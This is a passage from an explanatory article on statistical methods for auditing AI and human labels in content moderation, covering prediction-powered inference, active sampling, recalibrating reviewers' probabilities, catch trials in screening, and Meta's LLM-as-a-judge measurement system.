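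The standard error is about 0.8 points, compared with 1.8 points for an estimate that uses only the 300 human labels. Without the AI's labels, the platform would need more than 1,300 human labels to reach the same precision. The AI's labels help because the auditors only have to measure how far those labels are from the truth, and the difference is zero for most messages.

If the AI's labels are poor, adding them can make the estimate noisier than human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the AI's labels a weight λ, which it chooses from the data. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the result as:

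estimate = λ × average AI label over the unaudited cases + average of (human label − λ × AI label) over the audited cases

With λ = 0, this is the ordinary average of the human labels. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the AI is biased, as long as the audited cases are a random sample. If the human labels came only from escalated messages, the correction would measure the AI's errors on those messages and apply them to everything else.

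AI ratings can replace only some of the human ratings. Kim calculates that matching the precision of n human ratings takes at least n × (1 − R²) human ratings, however many AI ratings are added. R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the AI's ratings predict. If R² is 0.7, 65 human ratings and 2,000 AI ratings are as precise as 200 human ratings. More AI ratings could reduce the number of human ratings needed, but not below 60.

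### Giving uncertain cases more labels without excluding the rest

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, let the chance of a human label depend on the AI's uncertainty. Each case contributes its AI label, and a case that people label also contributes a weighted correction:

estimate = average over all cases of [ AI label + (human label − AI label) / p(i) ]

The second term applies only to cases that people label, and p(i) is the chance that case i gets a human label. If every case has the same chance, the method is prediction-powered inference. Zrnic and Candès make the chance proportional to the model's uncertainty. In their experiments on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, their method needed over 80% fewer labels than classical methods.

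The method resembles an escalation rule, except that a confident case still has some chance of reaching a person. If that chance is tiny, confident errors make the estimate very unstable. Suppose each slang insult has a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection because the AI's confidence is so high. There is a 94% chance that people label none of the 60. If they label one, it counts as 1,000 missed violations, which adds 10 percentage points to an estimate for all 10,000 messages.

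Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found this problem in a survey about approval of a presidential candidate. They trained the model on little data, so its uncertainty scores were poor, and choosing people by those scores gave less precise results than choosing them at random. Their solution mixes the two kinds of selection:

p(i) = (1 − ρ) × chance based on uncertainty + ρ × equal chance for everyone

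They choose ρ to minimise the expected noise, allowing for possible errors in the uncertainty scores. In the survey, the mixture did better than either method alone. An equal mixture of the 1 in 1,000 chance and the audit's 1 in 30 would give each slang insult a 1 in 58 chance of being labelled, so each labelled insult would count as 58 instead of 1,000.

A platform can apply such methods to a continuous stream of cases. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) simulates a stream of 10,000 items in which three AI judges score the items and people audit about 2,000 of them. That is a much larger share than the 3% of messages the platform audits.

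### A field experiment on reviewers' thresholds

Statistical corrections start from correct labels. Epping and colleagues tested ways to improve the labels on DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for prizes by classifying medical images. The 290 participants sorted blood cells into blasts and non-blasts, as the students had in the earlier experiments. A third of the images had known answers, and participants received feedback after each of those. The other two thirds were the images the researchers wanted labelled, and blasts always made up 20% of these.

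The researchers randomly divided the app's users into four groups. Blasts made up either 20% or 50% of the images with feedback, and participants gave either a yes-or-no answer or a probability. Feedback with 50% blasts made people miss fewer blasts but raise more false alarms, even though the images to be labelled contained the same share of blasts in every group. The share of blasts in the feedback therefore affects reviewers' thresholds separately from the share in the queue.

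Epping and colleagues then recalibrated the probabilities with this formula, where p is the reported probability and q is the corrected one:

ln( q / (1 − q) ) = α × ln( p / (1 − p) ) + β

They estimated α and β from the images with known answers, first for each person and then for the average of nine people's corrected answers. About 75% of the images with averages between 29% and 43% were blasts. With α = 1 and β = 1.7, a 36% average becomes 75%, and a 5% average becomes 22%. This correction moves many missed blasts above 50% but leaves most healthy cells below it. The table gives the results when 20% of the feedback images were blasts.

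| Labels | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, yes-or-no or probability | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person's probability, recalibrated | About 60% | About 3% |
| Nine yes-or-no answers combined | 28% | Below 3% |
| Nine recalibrated probabilities, averaged | About 55% | Below 3% |
| The same average, recalibrated again | About 9% | About 3% |

Recalibrating only the individual answers made the misses worse, probably because someone who often can't tell the cells apart should rarely report more than 50% when only 20% are blasts. Nine cautious answers that all lean slightly towards "blast" are much stronger evidence than any one of them. The second recalibration takes this into account, while averaging alone does not.

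The recalibrated averages reduced misses by more than they increased false alarms. Among 1,000 images with 200 blasts, the combined yes-or-no answers would miss 56 blasts. The recalibrated averages would miss 18 and raise about 24 false alarms, for a total of about 42 errors.

The benefit carried over to neural networks trained on the labels. When feedback contained 20% blasts, networks trained on yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blasts in new images, slightly less than the 28% missed in the labels. Networks trained on the fully recalibrated labels missed the fewest. However, every set of networks gave less well-calibrated probabilities than its training labels, so a developer might still need to recalibrate the model.

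The experiment covers one task, and its participants chose to compete for prizes. It also used a fixed share of blasts, whereas the mix in an escalation queue changes each time the model is retrained. A platform would then have to estimate α and β again.

### Changing the mix, or explaining it

A platform could instead add routine messages to the queue to bring its mix closer to that of ordinary work. If 40% of the 1,000 escalated messages break the rules, adding the 300 audit messages lowers that share only to 33%. Lowering it to 20% would take about 2,300 routine messages, more than twice the size of the queue. The audit messages should still look like all the others so that reviewers don't treat them differently.

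Screening researchers have tried the opposite, adding positive cases to a list where they are rare. Chen and Howe simulated the Australian practice of having two people read every mammogram in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016). In their alternative, one person read each image, and the time saved went to "catch trials", extra images that always contained a target. The share of images containing a target rose from 4% to 44% for each person. Participants knew why the extra images were there and received feedback on them.

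In the first experiment, people searched for a letter T in a noisy image. With catch trials, they found more targets but probably also raised more false alarms, and the evidence for better discrimination was weak. The second experiment used blurred discs that looked more like tumours. Catch trials almost tripled false alarms, to about 20%, and did not improve discrimination. Chen and Howe had hoped to run a clinical trial next but advised against one. Their participants were mostly students, and only 14 acted as first readers in each experiment, so small benefits could have gone undetected.

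Short bursts of practice have worked somewhat better. Chen and Howe describe an earlier experiment in which people searched X-rays of luggage for weapons and similar objects, with targets in 2% of images. Blocks of 40 images, half containing targets, with full feedback kept misses from rising but increased false alarms. In two later studies, with cancer screeners and airport staff, bursts also improved discrimination. But the effect can fade within a few dozen images. Wolfe (2016) reports in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that most other remedies tried in the laboratory failed.

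Telling reviewers how the system selected their cases takes little effort, but it may not be enough. Chen and Howe's participants knew why targets had become common, and their thresholds still shifted. Warnings also failed in Levari and colleagues' experiment with coloured dots. The explanation is still worth giving because it could prevent reviewers from expecting an even split, as people in the galaxy study may have done. A platform should measure the explanation's effect before relying on it.

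### Meta's measurement system

Meta combines several of these ideas to evaluate AI agents that answer customers for businesses. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes the process. An AI judge and a human reviewer label each sampled conversation independently. Their label stands if they agree; otherwise, a stronger reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning. Top annotators audit a sample of the decisions, and experts can overrule them. Meta also hides test conversations with known answers in the reviewers' ordinary queue.

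This process escalates cases where the AI judge and the human labeler disagree, rather than cases where the judge has low confidence, so it can catch the judge's confident mistakes. When both make the same mistake, the process misses it unless auditors also examine cases where they agree. It also needs a human label for every sampled conversation.

Luo and Gao relate the share of conversations that receive a positive label to the true share, p:

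expected share labelled positive = F + (T − F) × p

T is the share of truly positive conversations that reviewers label positive, and F is the share of truly negative conversations that they label positive. The net detection rate, T − F, is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels that carry no information. If T is 80%, F is 10% and reviewers label 24% of conversations positive, the true share of positive conversations is (24 − 10)/(80 − 10) = 20%.

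The AI judge had been in use for over a year before its first audit, and its separate components had looked acceptable. But at that audit, its net detection rate for failures caused by the agent's own limitations was −0.022, no better than chance. Over repeated audits and revisions, the rate rose to 0.550, compared with 0.611 for the combined human and AI process. For failures caused by missing business information, the judge's rate rose from 0.299 to 0.686, compared with 0.553 for the combined process.

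In two tests of whether the agent had completed the customer's task, the combined process was right about 82% of the time. The judge alone was right about 75% of the time in both tests, and people alone were right 68% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Luo and Gao give no confidence intervals for these differences. Many things changed between audits, so nobody can tell which change improved the judge.

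### When the error rates move

The formula works only if T and F stay the same, but people's rates often change. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study had a net detection rate of 0.61 in the session where half the cases were cancer and 0.50 in the clinic.

The effect on a correction can be large. In the earlier example, retraining lowers the share of violations in the queue from 40% to 20%, and reviewers with a d′ of 2 adjust their thresholds perfectly. The platform measures T and F in the first round and reuses them in the second.

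| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| True share of violations | 40% | 20% |
| Violations flagged (T) | 79% | 62% |
| Harmless messages flagged (F) | 11% | 5% |
| All messages flagged | 38% | 16% |
| Share of violations estimated with first-round rates | 40% | 7% |

The corrected figure for the second round is 7%, much further from the true 20% than the uncorrected 16%. The formula counts the whole drop in flags as a drop in violations, although part of it came from reviewers demanding more evidence.

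Luo and Gao warn that developers must measure the rates again after changes to the product, the traffic, the guidelines or the judge. In the example, a new escalation threshold or a retrained model also requires new measurements. An AI judge has no sense of normal that drifts during the day, but its rates can also change if the remaining violations are harder to recognise.

Remeasuring the second-round rates with standard errors of 5 percentage points for T and 2 for F would take about 200 messages with settled answers, roughly half of them violations. If the platform can draw a random sample from the current queue and settle the answers, prediction-powered inference is safer. It uses the difference between the reviewers' labels and the settled answers directly, so it does not assume that either error rate has stayed the same.

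### What each correction costs

The table compares the corrections on the invented platform, where people normally give 1,000 labels, one for each escalated message.

| Correction | Approximate cost | Distortion that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit of routine messages | 300 labels, plus experts to settle disagreements | Rare kinds of error may not appear in the sample |
| Stratified audit | The same, with a pilot first | Errors in a group that the pilot wrongly suggests is clean |
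| Prediction-powered inference | No labels beyond the audit | Any mistakes in the settled answers |
| Balanced feedback | 500 more answers, on messages with known answers | More false alarms |
| Probabilities from nine people, recalibrated | 13,500 answers, including those with feedback | A correction based on an old mix of cases |
| Explaining the selection | Almost nothing | Probably much of the threshold shift |
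| Independent human and AI labels | One human label per sampled case, plus a second for disagreements | Mistakes that people and the AI share |
| Correction by error rates | About 200 settled answers for each new mix | Large errors if the rates have changed |

The audit increases the platform's review work by 30%. If a better AI later reduced the queue to 200 messages, a 300-message audit would take more work than reviewing the escalated cases. The platform would then be under pressure to cut the audit, although the AI would be deciding more messages than before without human review.

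Meta adds settled disagreements to the sets it uses to test its reviewers, and the platform could do the same with some of its audit messages once their answers are settled. But Epping and colleagues advise keeping the cases that measure performance separate from those that give feedback. The test cases should have the same mix as real work, while the best feedback set may need more positives.
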